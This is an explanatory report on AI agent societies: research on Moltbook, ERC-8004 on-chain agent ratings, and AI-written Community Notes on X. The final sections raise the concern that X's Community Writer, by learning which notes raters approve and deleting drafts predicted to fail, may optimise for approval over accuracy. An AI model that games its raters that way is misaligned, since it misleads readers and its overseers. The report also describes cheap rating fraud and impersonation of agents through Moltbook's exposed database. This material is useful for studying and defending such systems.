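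Votes on comments were too rare to sort them by quality. Of the 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes, and there were only 1,084 downvotes in total. For posts, the team found almost no correlation between upvotes and length (0.063) or the presence of a link (0.018), and concluded that votes do not indicate quality. But length and links are poor measures of quality, so votes on posts might still have had some value.

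*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents learned from each other. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar posts have similar lists. In the first of two tests, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three most popular and the three least popular. If votes teach agents what to write, the agent's next ten posts should shift toward the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. On average they did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

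The second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another user's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. Random posts from the same day gave nearly the same result. The team calls this "interaction without influence". They also posted questions asking agents to name influential users or posts, but the answers did not converge or reliably refer to real users or posts.

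These tests measure what agents write about, not what they believe. If the insurer's agent read a post about the March cells and raised its estimate of a fault from 30% to 70%, its later posts would still be about battery fires, so their measured meaning would hardly change. Brach and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents did move towards the kind of content that attracted upvotes, so even the finding about topics is in dispute.

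The lack of influence might be due to missing memory. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that keep nothing between sessions. An agent without memory cannot learn from a discussion. Many agents also left too soon to learn much. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the 40 days ended.

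### Who wrote the checklist

The site's instructions explain much of this behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared them with the agents' activity. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. When the operator redesigned the checklist after 1 March, the number of daily posts halved.

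Moltbook is more centralised than it looks because its operator writes the list of things agents do, although it does not decide what they believe. The agents commented constantly and hardly ever voted because the list included commenting but not voting. If the list had included returning to their own threads, or looking for evidence against popular claims, the agents might have formed a very different network.

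### Who was behind the accounts

People were also behind some of the agents' activity. Ning Li tried to estimate how much from the timing of posts. An agent should post at fairly regular intervals when it follows its schedule, and at irregular ones when a person prompts it. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. The result is 0.18 for gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and 1.2 for gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours, which have the same average.

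Li treats a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. No clearly autonomous agent started any of six themes that had made the site famous, such as claims of consciousness and a new religion.

But irregular timing may also come from scripts that post in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues give this explanation for the irregular timing they found in 99 of the 100 most active agents, which typically acted again within four minutes and often within a second. Their study included comments, which Li left out, but a script that posts in bursts would still look human by Li's measure. The 54.8% is therefore not a reliable count of agents that people were steering.

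Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that their owners were paying closer attention, but an attentive owner may still let an agent write its own posts. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the text, but these had no significant relationship to timing. As a further clue, Brach and colleagues cite earlier research that found activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe.

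The shutdown followed a security failure. According to Li, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The news outlet 404 Media found that outsiders could use the open database to post as any agent. Li also identified four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments in the sample, with timing coordinated to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

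### What Moltbook reveals about collective knowledge

Human interference casts more doubt on the dramatic stories about Moltbook than on the finding that its agents hardly conversed. A post in which an agent founds a religion is weak evidence about AI if a person may have written it. But people reply to each other more than Moltbook's accounts did, so hidden human writers would probably have made the site look more conversational. Comment farms would have made it look less conversational, but threads were still flat in the 40-day sample, most of which dates from after the site reopened.

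The number of accounts that support a claim on such a site is weak evidence for it. If 88 agents report that a battery is safe, one person may own them all. Even the number of owners, 17,000, is only an upper limit on the number of independent sources, because many of their agents probably run on the same few models.

The studies do not show that agents are unable to pool knowledge in open networks. Moltbook gave its members no common question, no reason to think that others had information they lacked, and no reward for being right. On HiddenBench, agents with a common question shared far more once a procedure instructed them to exchange facts. Agents on Moltbook may also have learned from posts without replying, which public data would not show. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site thinly imitates human behaviour or whether agents' social behaviour,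 if it exists, takes a different form from human conversation.

Moltbook's agents disclosed some private information, but not the kind that helps agents pool knowledge. Brach et al. and Zerhoudi et al. both found passwords or access keys in public posts.

Posts may also influence agents that never visit the site, if developers later train models on those posts. Brach and colleagues tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Moltbook posts. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers over common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the heaviest training. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21.4%, and with the lightest training, Reddit text lowered the score slightly more than Moltbook text did. Open forum text seems to be poor training material whether people or agents write it. If several developers used the same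 text, their models could also pick up the same errors.

### A public registry of ratings

Moltbook's votes did little to help readers decide whom to trust. ERC-8004 is a standard for a public record that agents can consult before they deal with a stranger. It runs on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all ERC-8004 identity and rating records on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026.

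An agent first registers an identity, which can link to a file describing its services. Suppose the repair firm's agent has registered, and the insurer's agent pays it to inspect a connector. The insurer's agent can then record a score, say 95, with two labels it chooses to describe what the score measures, and link to a file with details such as proof of payment. It can later mark the rating as withdrawn, but the original entry stays visible. Anybody can attach a reply to the rating. The registry rejects ratings from the accounts that own or operate the rated agent.

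This last rule stops only the most obvious fraud, because the repair firm could open a second account and use it to rate itself. Xiong and colleagues also found that few ratings can be tied to a verifiable transaction. Even honest scores are hard to combine, since one client's 95 may be a success rate and another's a measure of speed. A single extreme score can also distort the average. If nine clients give an agent 90 and a tenth gives it −1,000, its average is −19.

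Manipulation is also very cheap. The median cost was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. If these are costs per entry, a thousand false ratings would cost $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base, far less than the thousands of dollars it took to capture the top rank in Anduin's payment-based ratings.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers that appeared to be coordinating, as they would if one party controlled many accounts. They then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

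| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a service to contact | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Ethereum, most reviewers were suspect, but they had rated only about a quarter of the agents with ratings. On the other two blockchains, most agents had suspect ratings, and at least nine in ten of those agents had no other valid rating. A buyer who discarded the suspect ratings there would usually have no valid ratings left. Most registered identities were also placeholders, so the numbers of agents and ratings are poor measures of how much real business takes place.

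These flags can mark honest raters and miss coordinated ones, because the ledger does not record who controls an account. If a marketplace submits ratings on behalf of its customers, honest customers may look like one coordinated group. A patient attacker who makes each account behave differently may escape notice. A flag also doesn't show whether the rated agent does good work. A competitor could buy obviously fake praise for a good agent to make it look dishonest.

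The overall finding would hold even if many of the flags were mistaken. If a fifth of them were wrong and the method missed no false reviewers, false reviewers would still make up about 59% of reviewers on Ethereum, 47% on BNB Smart Chain and 72% on Base. But even one mistaken flag can seriously harm an individual agent. A small repair firm with two genuine customers could lose its whole record if both used a marketplace that the method mistook for a fraud.

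### Notes that need support from both sides

On both Moltbook and ERC-8004, one party can repeat a claim to make it look as if many agree. X (formerly Twitter) designed its Community Notes to make that harder. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note to all users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

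A formula separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the formula infers from past ratings. For the note n, fₙ is how strongly it appeals to one viewpoint, and iₙ is the support that remains once viewpoint is taken into account. The note's score is iₙ.

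Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and that μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for all of them. The first note averages 0.8 in each group, so iₙ is 0.4 and fₙ is 0. The second averages 1.0 in the larger group and 0.2 in the smaller one, so iₙ is 0.2 and fₙ is 0.4. A plain average would favour the second note, by 0.92 to 0.80, but the formula gives the first note twice the score of the second. In practice, the formula also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

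The rule deals with correlated errors without anyone having to measure them, because a shared bias is a less likely explanation when opponents agree. But the formula rewards notes that both sides accept, and both sides may still believe the same falsehood.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people, but that only people rate the notes. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the limits X places on these writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. After that, its daily quota depends on its record, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that got enough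 ratings to count. A writer with a record of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. A better record lets a writer submit more notes but gives it no control over whether X shows them.

#### How the AI notes fared

Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI-written notes do better than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of them. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts.

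| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, counting only people who rated every note on the post (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The first row compares notes on different posts. X gives AI writers posts that users have already flagged, whereas people may write about anything, and many human notes concern cryptocurrency spam. The second row compares notes on the same posts, but AI writers had to wait for the flags. Two thirds of the human notes on these posts came first, and the typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for an AI note. The third row is the fairest comparison, but it uses so few ratings that hardly any notes pass, and the difference is not statistically significant.

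When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The AI notes were therefore slightly better liked overall, and no group clearly preferred the human notes.

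Raters said the AI notes had better sources and less biased language than human notes. Their main complaint was that the AI notes were unnecessary. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, they found this complaint in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of critical ratings of human notes. R Street Institute describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An agent can know a fact and still misjudge whether anyone needs it, as agents in the hidden-profile experiments often did when they left out the facts that mattered.

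#### Who writes and who decides

Note writing soon became concentrated in a few AI systems. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI Bots Now Write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026). X set up the programme to draw on many voices, but in June X's own Community Writer alone wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who built it. If Community Writer regularly overlooks some kind of falsehood, the people who still write notes have to catch it.

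People still contribute. Of the posts that had a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI notes and were satisfied with them. But some people may have stopped writing because an AI note was already there, and the data fit both explanations. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. X had no comparison group without AI writers, but AI and human contributions overlap so little that AI writers probably account for much of the increase.

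All these figures measure raters' approval. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of sampled notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. The Community Writer learns from past ratings which notes people like and discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. Its high approval rate may therefore partly reflect skill at predicting ratings, which would be a problem wherever raters tend to be wrong.

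Raters' time is the scarcest resource in the system. In the R Street Institute data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for enough support or enough ratings to reach a verdict. To save raters' time, the Community Writer deletes its own notes when a statistical model predicts that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. People still decide which notes X shows, but a prediction now replaces their verdict on some notes.
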